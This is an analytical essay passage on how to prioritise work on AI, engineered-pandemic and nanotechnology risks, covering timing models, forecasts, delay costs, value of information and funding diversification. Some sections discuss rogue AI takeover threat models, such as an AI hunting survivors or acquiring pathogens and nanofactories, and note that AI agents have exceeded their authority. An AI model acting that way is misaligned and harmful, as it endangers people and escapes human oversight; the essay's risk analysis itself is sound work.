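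Addressing shared causes can offer larger gains. Suppose that AI and biological catastrophes can happen only if cooperation between the great powers breaks down, which has a 20% chance. After a breakdown, an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance and a biological one, independently, has a 15% chance. The overall risks are still 10% and 3%, but they are no longer independent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.5%. Eliminating the biological risk would remove only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 if the risks were independent, because half the time that a biological catastrophe happened, an AI catastrophe would happen too. Halving the chance of a breakdown would remove 5.75 points.

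Defences that work late in a disaster can also cover several risks. In a model Howes describes, a disaster causes extinction only if it starts, spreads and then reaches the last survivors. If refuges halved the chance of the last step for both pandemics and nanotechnology weapons, they would halve both invented risks, removing 1.75 percentage points in total. They might do almost nothing against a rogue AI that was looking for survivors, so a measure that cut AI's invented 10% risk by a fifth would still do more, removing 2 points.

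Joint projects also do better under Martin and Pindyck's rule, because society pays once for two benefits. In their example with three catastrophes, averting the second and third separately scored 1.41. If a single policy averted both at the cost of one, the score would be 2.2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.76. They suggest that a policy against nuclear terrorism might also help against bioterrorism, and treat the two as one catastrophe with a higher frequency.

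A second benefit isn't always large enough to matter. If an inspection system would cut every risk by the same fraction, covering biology as well as AI would add 30% to the benefit from reducing AI risk, but covering nanotechnology would add only 5%. A system designed for AI alone could easily be more than 5% better at reducing AI risk. Nanotechnology would then be a poor reason to broaden the system, unless including it took almost no extra work.

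Some actions lower one risk and raise another. A machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad reports that Ord and others oppose developing such machines for this reason. If the machine removed 0.001 points of natural risk but added 0.002 points through misuse, humanity would be safer without it.

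## Which technology comes first, and how each changes the others

People can already engineer dangerous pathogens, but an AI system that nobody can stop may be a few years or several decades away, and atomically precise manufacturing (APM) may never arrive. The timing affects how much work others will have done on each risk before humanity has to face it. The order matters too, because an earlier technology can make later ones safer or more dangerous.

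### Cotton-Barratt's timing model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when each danger will arrive, but future workers will also address the ones that come later. People working today can supply a large share of all the work that will ever go into a danger ten years away, but only a small share for one 80 years away. Because extra work brings diminishing returns, a month of their time does more good on the nearer danger.

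He tests the idea on AI by splitting it into two problems. In the "soon" problem, S, AI with roughly human-level general ability arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" problem, L, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. The model has four steps:

1. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance that people will face the problem, p, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it.
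2. Returns are logarithmic, as in his model of problems of unknown difficulty. The chance that one extra unit of work solves the problem is therefore proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution.
3. Work done long in advance may suit the wrong kind of machine. A factor n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be.
4. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives:

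p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare early AI with later AI. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and later AI would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI would do about three times as much good as one on later AI.

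This assumes that today's work has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also considers the opposite extreme, in which each field grows exponentially from its current size. Adding 1% to the work done so far then adds 1% to the total at every later date, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work done up to now. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Under this assumption, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

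Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two. He concludes that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that people may be putting too little work into the early scenarios. His colleagues' guesses for r(L)/r(S) alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, so using a different person's numbers could reverse the answer. He also suspects that people avoid early scenarios out of embarrassment, because someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance will, 99 times out of 100, look as if they wasted their career.

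### When each technology might arrive

In 2022, Snodin estimated a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He added about 3% for the case in which AI comes first and speeds up nanotechnology research. He got the 3% by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would deliver it by 2040. Assuming the technology is feasible, his median arrival date was around 2110. He described these numbers as made up and unstable, and nobody seems to have published better ones.

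AI forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

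These dates are for different things, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI's date is a target for one kind of work, and the company has a reason to sound confident. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its medians apply only if such AI arrives before 2100.

Even the latest of these medians puts general AI 60 years before Snodin's median for nanotechnology. The AI forecasts also change his other numbers. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is now 60% instead of 16%, the route through AI would have a 12% chance of producing advanced nanotechnology by then (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). The route without AI would fall below 1%, because AI is less likely to be absent. Nearly all of the near-term danger from nanotechnology would then depend on what happens in AI.

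The same forecasts strengthen the case for working on early AI. If AI before 2035 were as likely as AI in the following 50 years and nothing else changed, Cotton-Barratt's first model would give a ratio of 15 and his second a ratio of 3. But other things have changed, especially the amount of work on AI safety, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

### Future work and present neglect

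An appendix to Cotton-Barratt's report extends the first model to any two existential risks. It adds a factor for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. He expects this factor to matter little, as in his earlier work.

The model divides by all the work a problem will have received before the deadline, whereas the earlier rough comparison of the three fields divided by present yearly spending and put nanotechnology 40 times ahead of AI. If AI arrives in ten years and its safety receives $1 billion a year until then, the total is $10 billion. If APM arrives in 80 years and work on its dangers stays at $1 million a year, the total is $80 million. With the earlier risk figures of 10 percentage points for AI and 0.4 for nanotechnology, and equal tractability, nanotechnology's lead shrinks to a factor of five.

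Nanotechnology's advantage from being neglected disappears if people take more interest as the technology approaches. If work on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) received $1 billion a year in its last ten years, its total would also be about $10 billion, and AI would come out 25 times ahead. Nanotechnology may look neglected today mainly because its deadline is so far off. Leaving the work to people who join later does, however, depend on them starting in time.

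Engineered biology is an early risk by this reasoning, because nobody in 2060 can help prevent a pandemic in 2030. Any priority AI receives under the model therefore also applies to engineered biology.

### Monitoring with agreed triggers

If Snodin is right to expect a long warning before advanced nanotechnology matures, governments can wait to see what the machines are like before regulating them. Based on his guess about how likely the machines eventually built are to resemble Drexler's designs, detailed rules written now for those designs would have about a 20% chance of suiting the real machines. Suppose that rules written after the first warning would have an 80% chance, provided the warning came early enough and officials acted on it. Waiting is then the better policy if the chance of an early warning that officials act on is above 25%, since 80% of 25% is 20%.

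A trigger is an observable result for which people have agreed on a response in advance. Agreeing early matters because the scientists who achieve the result, and the companies that paid for it, will have reasons to call it harmless. The triggers below are only examples.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A protein or DNA device builds useful structures by positioning molecules | Review the field every six months instead of every year, and pay for an independent technical assessment |
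| A project spends over $100 million a year on APM, or leading researchers suddenly stop publishing | Ask governments to find out who is paying and why |
| A machine makes most of the parts for another like itself | Open treaty talks and publish draft limits on what such machines may make |
| AI systems carry out months of laboratory research with little human help | Assume that every later stage will be shorter, and start each response one stage sooner |

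The plan is most likely to fail because research speeds up. Suppose that 15 years would normally pass between the first trigger and a dangerous machine, and that governments need seven years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. That leaves eight years to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the 15 years become seven and a half, and the margin shrinks to six months. If AI triples the pace, the machine arrives after five years, two years before the treaty and inspections are in place.

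This is why the table includes the last trigger, which could easily be the first to go off. Drafting rules and inspection plans in advance would also help. If the drafts cut the governments' seven years to three, the plan would still work with research at almost five times the normal pace.

The plan also has less dramatic weaknesses. A state could hide its project. Funders could lose interest after 20 quiet years, or officials could ignore an alarm after a few false ones. And the trigger isn't binding, so a government that promised to open talks may refuse when the time comes because it wants the machines.

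Monitoring can't replace acting now on engineered biology and rogue AI. Dangerous pathogens exist, and AI agents have already exceeded their authority in ways that a sensible list of triggers for action would have included.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. He thought people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how quickly it developed and which technologies came before it. In biology, for example, they could speed up work on vaccines while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

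Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds it hard to say which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. He has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. He advises continually re-examining each line of work, with independent evaluators from different backgrounds.

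He also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power as a whole, but it plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue.

Nielsen's doubts apply much less to measures such as stockpiling respirators or cleaning indoor air, which hardly anyone could use as a weapon. AI is the difficult case. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence as a technology to promote, arguing that it would help to reduce other risks, but Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

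### The argument for AI before nanotechnology

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the reasoning:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway.
2. Once it exists, a superintelligence could help to reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
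3. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both.
4. The total risk therefore seems lowest if people develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Yudkowsky (2008) reaches the same preferred order by asking whether each technology would help people deal with the other. He expects a successful, friendly AI to help considerably with nanotechnology. He can't see how nanotechnology would make a friendly AI easier to develop, and the enormous computers it might provide could make AI easier to build without making it safer.

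To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that nanotechnology carries a 5% risk if people face it alone and a 0.5% risk if a safe superintelligence helps them, and that AI carries a 10% risk whenever it comes.

| Order | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, then AI | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 | 14.5% |
| AI, then nanotechnology | 1 − 0.90 × 0.995 | About 10.5% |

In the example, putting AI first lowers the risk by four percentage points. But rushing to achieve this order leaves less time to make AI safe. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) calls this the main problem with the strategy. The advantage disappears if rushing raises the risk from AI from 10% to about 14%. Bostrom asked for great care as well as speed, but a project may not be able to have both.

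AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several reasons some people doubt that faster AI development is dangerous. Two of them are that faster work might make progress smoother, and that safety research is probably more useful just before somebody builds the risky system. The second reason supports a different policy, also on the list, of getting close to dangerous AI and then stopping to do the safety work. A developer who followed this policy would need to be willing to wait while rivals caught up.

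The example also assumes that nanotechnology would otherwise come first. Suppose the chance of that is only 2%. Hurrying AI then avoids the four points of risk in one case out of 50, but raises the risk from AI in all of them. It lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about 0.08 points to the risk from AI. The argument was stronger in 2003, when Phoenix thought that molecular manufacturing might arrive within ten years. AI now seems very likely to come first anyway, so speeding it up would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from nanotechnology.

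The premises can also be disputed. *Sooner or later* in the first premise could mean much later if governments cooperated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such cooperation, and describes the companies racing towards superintelligence as stuck in a collective action problem, to the extent that they worry about catastrophe at all.

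Nielsen objects to the second premise because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. In the example, if it only halved the risk from nanotechnology, to 2.5%, putting AI first would lower the total risk by little more than two percentage points instead of four. Even a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted might not protect anyone else.

Whoever had nanotechnology first could conceivably use it to find and stop reckless AI projects. In 2002, Bostrom allowed one main exception to his view that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology: nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human brain into a computer, which some people might consider a better way to reach superintelligence. Both possibilities require humanity to survive nanotechnology first.

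### What a delay would cost

Superintelligence might also protect people from dangers other than nanotechnology, so delaying it could increase the risk from those dangers even if APM never arrives. McAleese tries to estimate this increase using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up afterwards. Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks but gives researchers more time to reduce the step risk.

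McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he estimates that the state risks add about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less than a year of research would remove. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligence would clearly be right.

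Risks from other new technologies make it harder to decide whether to delay AI. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and two groups of other man-made risks come to about 8% over a century. McAleese compares this with Ord's 10% for AI and leaves open whether a delay would help. The case for a delay depends on how much each risk changes in a year. If the 8% were spread evenly over the century, delaying AI by a year would add 0.08 percentage points of risk, less than a tenth of the reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment research.

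By McAleese's own numbers, then, waiting is still better. The most doubtful number is the one point a year, which amounts to assuming that the alignment problem takes about 50 years to solve. He expects diminishing returns eventually, after which further delay would do more harm than good. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, which would change the order in which the technologies arrive without taking time away from alignment research, though he admits that the necessary coordination may be difficult.

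A related idea is to work on alignment now and leave everything else until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises this as an objection to its own case for preparing more widely. The objection is that if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

The objection is fairly convincing about nanotechnology if APM arrives after superintelligence. It is much less convincing about biology, because an engineered pandemic could happen before anyone builds an aligned superintelligence. An AI system well short of superintelligence could also make such a pandemic more likely.

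### How each technology feeds the others

AI tools for protein design may bring APM closer, and related tools can speed up work on both vaccines and dangerous organisms. In a later essay on why experts disagree about AI risk, Nielsen points out that work on such organisms now takes considerable expertise and resources, and that a superintelligence would greatly reduce the need for both. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but he thinks this protection is unstable because others can remove it cheaply or build models without it.

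Nanotechnology could in turn make computers better and cheaper. Snodin thought this might bring transformative AI forward, and guessed that this would happen before any new weapons appeared. Cheap computers could also make AI harder to control. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which powerful computers are so abundant that many groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Small teams might have no safety staff, and inspectors would have trouble finding them all.

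This link makes the order of arrival matter more. In the example above, AI carried a 10% risk whichever technology came first. If cheap computers from nanotechnology raised that risk to 15%, the total risk if nanotechnology came first would be about 19% instead of 14.5%. Anyone who thinks nanotechnology is close therefore has a reason to care who would control the computers it produces, apart from any danger from its weapons.

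A rogue AI might also use a pathogen or a nanofactory to harm people, which is why lists of risks count some disasters twice. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently powerful AI to develop molecular nanotechnology quickly and use it to act on the world at great speed. If he is right, APM could become a danger before any human laboratory was close to building it, without the decades of visible development that Snodin describes.

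### Whether controlling the means is a defence against rogue AI

If a rogue AI would need dangerous biology or nanotechnology, then regulating these might protect people from the AI. Nielsen argues more broadly that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. Companies have a reason to pay for alignment, because it makes their products more useful. They have much less reason to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so he thinks far too little work goes into that part of safety.

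People can support this approach even if they disagree about rogue AI, because screening DNA orders makes it harder for a terrorist, a careless researcher or an AI system using a false name to obtain dangerous DNA.

One objection is that a capable system would find another way. One commenter on Nielsen's essay imagined AI systems that already controlled robots and much of the world's infrastructure, and so might need no special technology to act together against people. Another argued that imperfect defences of this kind only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution.

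The strength of the reply depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose a rogue AI has three independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each equally likely to succeed, and regulators block one completely.

| Chance that each way succeeds | Risk with three ways open | Risk with two ways open | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 19% | 30% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 14% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

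Blocking one way to cause harm removes almost a third of the danger from a weak system but almost none from a very strong one. Controls on dangerous technologies are therefore most useful against the first AI systems that could do serious harm, and against people who use AI to do it. They are a poor substitute for alignment if systems become much more capable than those first ones. But delaying disaster still helps if researchers can use the extra time. If McAleese is right that a year of alignment research removes a percentage point of risk, a control that delayed disaster by two years could be well worth adopting.

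The argument supports biosecurity more than it supports regulating APM. DNA suppliers and laboratories exist now, and an AI that wanted a pathogen would probably have to deal with some of them, at least until it had its own robots and laboratories. There are no nanofactories for it to seize, and if it could invent one by itself, the proposed rules for human developers would hardly stop it, since it would already be ignoring human instructions. Limits on what a nanofactory can make would protect people from a rogue AI only once such factories were common.

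## Choosing when the estimates are unreliable

Many of the numbers in these comparisons could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is hundreds of times higher than the superforecasters', and nobody has measured how much an extra dollar reduces any of the three risks. Errors of that size can easily change which risk ranks first. A funder could act on the average of the plausible estimates, pay for research before deciding, divide the money among the three risks, or look for measures that would help against whichever risk turns out to be largest.

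### Acting on the average

Someone who pays for AI research and ignores nanotechnology is acting as if AI research does more good, even if they refuse to estimate the benefits. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* makes this point about problems whose cost nobody can predict, unlike giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but has a cost people could estimate fairly well. If funders make such judgements anyway, it seems better to make them openly and choose the grant with the highest expected value.

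The average of the possible outcomes can be very different from the best guess. Suppose a funder's best guess is that a nanotechnology grant would achieve 1 unit of good, but she thinks 0.1 and 10 are just as likely. The average is (0.1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3, or 3.7, and 90% of it comes from the most optimistic case. An AI grant that is certain to achieve 2 units is twice as good as the nanotechnology grant if she compares best guesses, but about half as good if she compares averages.

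Now suppose she knows even less, and thinks 0.01, 1 and 100 are equally likely. The average rises to about 34, so the grant looks nine times better although she has learned nothing in its favour. This is a good reason to distrust choices that depend on small chances of great success, since almost any project can look attractive to a funder who is uncertain enough about it. Her evidence may also be too coarse to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, although the two give very different averages.

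Picking the highest estimate from a long list makes this worse. If ten projects would each achieve 1 unit, and each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the truth, at least one estimate will almost certainly be 2. A funder who picks that project will get half of what she expected. She can correct for this by moving every estimate towards what a typical project achieves, with the largest adjustments for the estimates that have the weakest evidence.

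The think tank Rethink Priorities uses a cruder correction in a model for dividing donations. Its *Methodology* describes one risk profile that discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes and counts the rest in full. Under this rule, a project with a 2% chance of success would lose much of its value, while one with a 10% chance would keep most of it. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

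Philosophers also worry about how to weigh tiny chances of astronomically good outcomes. One possible answer is that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a pleasant future with 100 billion happy people alive at any time, and suggests that no future could be good enough to justify trading this one for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. An upper limit doesn't affect the choice between AI, biology and nanotechnology, because the value of survival is the same for all three and cancels out of the comparison. The small chances that matter for this choice are the chances that a grant makes any difference.

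A defender of expected value can reply that small chances add up. If 100 funders each back a project with an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. This is a reasonable defence of taking many different risks, but 100 projects on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would not be independent, because none of them would prevent anything if the technology is impossible.

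Funders also need to average the chance of success rather than the difficulty of the problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* accepts that only the mean of a problem's tractability, not its spread, matters in the three-factor formula, but calls this misleading for all-or-nothing problems. Suppose a treaty needs about 600 units of total effort to succeed, and supporters already plan to provide 610. If the requirement is somewhere between 590 and 610, they will certainly succeed. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 1,100, the best guess is still 600, but their chance of success is only 51%. A funder who assumed the requirement was exactly 600 would value the effort at almost twice what it is worth.

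### Studying the question first

Research can be worth funding even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe itself, because it can lead to a better choice. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people study the question first.

Suppose each unit of money spent on AI work yields 2 units of benefit for certain. Each unit spent on nanotechnology work yields 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it yields 1 on average. A funder who has to choose blind should choose AI and get 2. If she could find out first, she would choose nanotechnology in the one case in ten where the work succeeds and AI in the other nine:

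0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Knowing the answer raises the expected benefit by 40%, from 2 to 2.8. If the study uses a fraction x of her budget, the remaining money yields 2.8 × (1 − x). This is more than 2 as long as x is below 0.8 ÷ 2.8, so she should be willing to spend up to about 29% of the budget on a study that settles the question.

Few studies settle a question completely. Suppose a study would give a favourable result 80% of the time if the nanotechnology work would succeed, and 5% of the time if it would fail. The chance of a favourable result would then be 12.5%, and that result would raise the probability of success from 10% to 64%. Choosing nanotechnology after a favourable result and AI otherwise yields 2.55, so the study is worth up to about 22% of the budget.

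A weaker study can be worth nothing. If it correctly predicted only half of the successes and wrongly predicted success in 30% of the failures, a favourable result would raise the probability of success to about 16%. Nanotechnology would still yield only 1.6 on average, so the funder would choose AI whatever the study found.

The example also assumes that nanotechnology could absorb the whole budget, which such a small field probably couldn't. If only 5% of the money could earn the high return and the rest had to go to AI, perfect knowledge would raise the expected benefit from 2 to 2.04, and the study would be worth about 2% of the budget. For a foundation with $100 million, that is still $2 million, enough to pay for several technical reviews.

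This is why a funder should consider how much money a good answer would redirect. *Prioritization when size matters* recommends choosing what to investigate by both the current estimate and how far investigation might change it. Its example is climate change, which looked like a poor choice for effective altruists because so many others already funded it. But the subject is so large and varied that further research was likely to find some good opportunities, and climate work has since become an important part of what the movement funds. The estimates for APM are also very uncertain, but the field has no room for large grants for now, so it justifies a study costing a few million dollars at most.

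The main objection is that research may not resolve the uncertainty that matters. The National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's calculations in 2006, and feasibility was still in dispute nine years later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the two groups were paid to argue for four months and hardly changed their estimates. Another report on the probability of an AI takeover might not change anyone's decision.

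Narrower questions seem more promising, such as how much friction there is in nanoscale bearings or whether Chen and colleagues' methods still work after further training. Each answer could change what a funder pays for next, even if the total risk from AI or nanotechnology remained just as uncertain.

Study also delays action. A foundation that spends three years deciding between AI and biology helps with neither in the meantime, and both dangers are already close. It could avoid most of this delay by giving the bulk of its money to its current best guess while the research continues. Waiting is much safer with APM, where people can use agreed warning signs to decide when to look again.

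### Dividing the money

People often cite uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but the reason they have in mind may be diminishing returns, disagreement between moral or empirical outlooks, or a dislike of variance.

Diminishing returns can justify dividing the money even when nothing is uncertain. In the earlier invented example, a large funder would start with nanotechnology and add biology once the next unit of funding would do as much good in biology. *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying* points out that uncertainty only makes this switching point harder to find.

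Open Philanthropy used a similar argument in its 2016 essay *Worldview diversification*. It guessed that, in fields such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much once the best opportunities have funding. Suppose there are ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and a budget of ten units. Putting all ten units into the best cause achieves 5 × 2 = 10, while giving one unit to each cause achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

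A donor with only $1,000 can't noticeably lower the value of the next dollar given to AI safety, which may receive about $1 billion a year. If AI safety is the best place for her first dollar, it is also the best place for her last. Diminishing returns would be a reason to divide her money only if she were giving on the scale of a whole field's budget. Of the three fields, only work on APM, at an assumed $1 million a year, is small enough that a rich individual might give that much.

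Worldview diversification means dividing resources among several sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still does this. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It argues that there may be no neutral way to compare them, because someone who cares about present-day people and someone who counts all sentient beings over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing its money this way will not do the most good by any single standard.

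The 2016 essay also describes an agreement between people with different values, made before they know who will be rich. Each might promise to spend some of the money on what the others care about if they end up with most of it. At the essay's rate of diminishing returns, cutting a favourite cause's share from all of the money to a tenth halves the good done there, but a person who turns out to be poor gains far more than the rich person loses.

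These arguments do little to support a split between AI, biology and nanotechnology. All three belong to Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk worldview, and people who disagree about which is most dangerous usually all want humanity to survive. They disagree mostly about facts, so a funder can average the competing estimates, weighting each by its probability. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI's risk is 10% and a 40% chance that it is 1% can use 6.4%. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that if returns don't diminish, the best response to this kind of uncertainty is to give everything to the cause with the highest average.

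Values can still affect the choice somewhat, because biosecurity also benefits people alive today. A large foundation that can't decide how much the far future matters might therefore give biosecurity more than its share of existential risk would suggest. Small donors have less reason to do this. The 2016 essay says worldview diversification makes no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving also thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on a single area.

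Ordinary investors diversify because they dislike variance. They would usually rather have a safe return than an even chance of doubling their money or losing it all, because the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help. A philanthropist whose grants all fail isn't ruined in the same way, so Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about this kind of risk.

The case for being risk-neutral is even stronger with extinction. A grant with a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 2 percentage points gives humanity the same chance of survival as a grant that is certain to lower it by 1 point. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should be indifferent between them.

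Dividing the money can still raise a donor's chance of making some difference herself. If two independent projects each have a 10% chance of working, backing both gives her a 19% chance of contributing to at least one success, compared with 10% if she backs only one. This could keep her motivated, and there is nothing wrong with that, but she contributes half as much to each project, so the expected benefit to the people she wants to protect is the same.

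So a small donor who wants to reduce existential risk should normally give everything to one cause, even if she is very unsure which is best. Large funders have stronger reasons to divide their money. One practical reason, given in the 2016 essay, is that a foundation that already employs specialists in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one later looks most important.

### What the portfolio tools recommend

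Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder, released in 2024, shows how such assumptions affect the division of a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users choose how fast returns diminish, how likely projects are to fail or backfire, and how much they dislike risk. With no risk aversion, the tool often allocates the whole budget to existential risk. In one example, slight risk aversion moved all the money to global health and animal welfare.

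The rule in that example treats good outcomes as less likely than they are. In a simple version, it raises the probability of success to the power of 1.54, so a 10% chance counts as about 2.9%. The nanotechnology work in the earlier example would then score 0.29 instead of 1, while the AI work, which was certain to succeed, would still score 2. A donor who uses this rule gives up some expected benefit to be more confident of achieving something.

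In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds. Its model scores each fund under several worldviews, then allocates a $200 million budget in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. There is no agreed way to combine the worldviews, so the current version averages the results of six methods.

Rethink Priorities reports that the first distribution came to just over $700,000. That is less than one of the model's $2 million steps, so diminishing returns give little reason to divide it. The main reason has to be disagreement about values and risk, or an expectation that the fund will grow.

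The model is less help in choosing between existential risks than its detail suggests. At launch it included one fund each for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and none for nanotechnology. Rethink Priorities could include only funds that it could vet and get data for, and says that leaving one out is not a judgement on it. Rethink Priorities has less confidence in the split among these three funds than in the rest of the allocation, because the relative sizes of the risks are so uncertain. Small changes in the estimates of those sizes can shift a lot of money. A funder can use the model to see which assumptions matter, but still has to make its own estimate of the most important one, the relative sizes of the risks.

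### Measures that help against many risks

Another response is to make civilisation better at surviving disasters in general. The critics who faulted Ord for neglecting tractability recommend this because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented event, and some dangers may be unknown. They would protect the systems that keep survivors alive, such as food, water, medicine and shelter, and those needed to rebuild, such as energy and stored knowledge.

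Food reserves could help in more than one kind of disaster. A nuclear war that darkened the sky could ruin harvests, as could a pandemic that kept farmers and drivers at home. If a person needs 220 kilograms of grain a year and grain costs $250 a tonne, a year's supply costs $55 per person, not counting storage. Feeding eight billion people for a year would cost $440 billion, while feeding 80 million would cost $4.4 billion. The smaller reserve might be enough for humanity to recover, but a government that wants to save most of its citizens would need a much larger one.

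Broad measures are less sensitive to errors in any one estimate. The invented risks used earlier were 10% for AI, 3% for biology and 0.5% for nanotechnology, and this example adds 2% for dangers nobody has thought of. A broad measure that removes 5% of every risk except AI would remove 0.275 percentage points in total, while a project that removes 3% of AI's risk would remove 0.3 points. If the AI estimate were ten times too high, the AI project would remove only 0.03 points, whereas the broad measure would still remove 0.14 points if the biology estimate were ten times too high.

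The main objection, as with refuges, is that resilience may do little against a rogue AI, which could search for hidden grain stores and stop survivors from rebuilding. In the invented example, AI accounts for almost two-thirds of the total risk, and the broad measure does not reduce that part at all.

An AI catastrophe could also make work on other risks useless. Rethink Priorities allows for this in some of its worldviews by reducing the score of every fund outside AI by the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. If that probability were 10%, the broad measure's 0.275 points would fall to about 0.25. This loss is fairly small, so the more serious weakness of food reserves is that they do nothing to reduce the AI risk.

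Better institutions are less open to this objection. A government that listens to scientists, acts on warnings and keeps its agreements would be better at both regulating AI and handling a pandemic. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that institutions could shape the future for a very long time even if humanity was never going to die out. But while funders who choose institutions rely less on uncertain estimates of the risks, they are less sure what their money will achieve, because the effects of a grant for better government are much harder to predict than those of a tonne of grain.

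Stronger institutions can also do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would be authoritarian enough to make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. We therefore still need to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of "broad" measures.

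### Personal fit

For someone choosing a career, the most useful information may be how productive she would be in each field. Suppose a typical researcher would do 1 unit of good in nanotechnology and 3 in AI. A chemist might be five times as productive as that researcher in nanotechnology, but only half as productive in AI. She would then do 5 units of good in nanotechnology and 1.5 in AI.

More generally, she should choose nanotechnology if her advantage there is larger than the advantage of AI for a typical researcher. In this example she is ten times better suited to nanotechnology, so she should choose it unless a typical researcher would do more than ten times as much good in AI. Her fit is also much easier to test than an existential risk is to measure. She can spend a few months on a trial project in each field and ask experienced people to judge the results.

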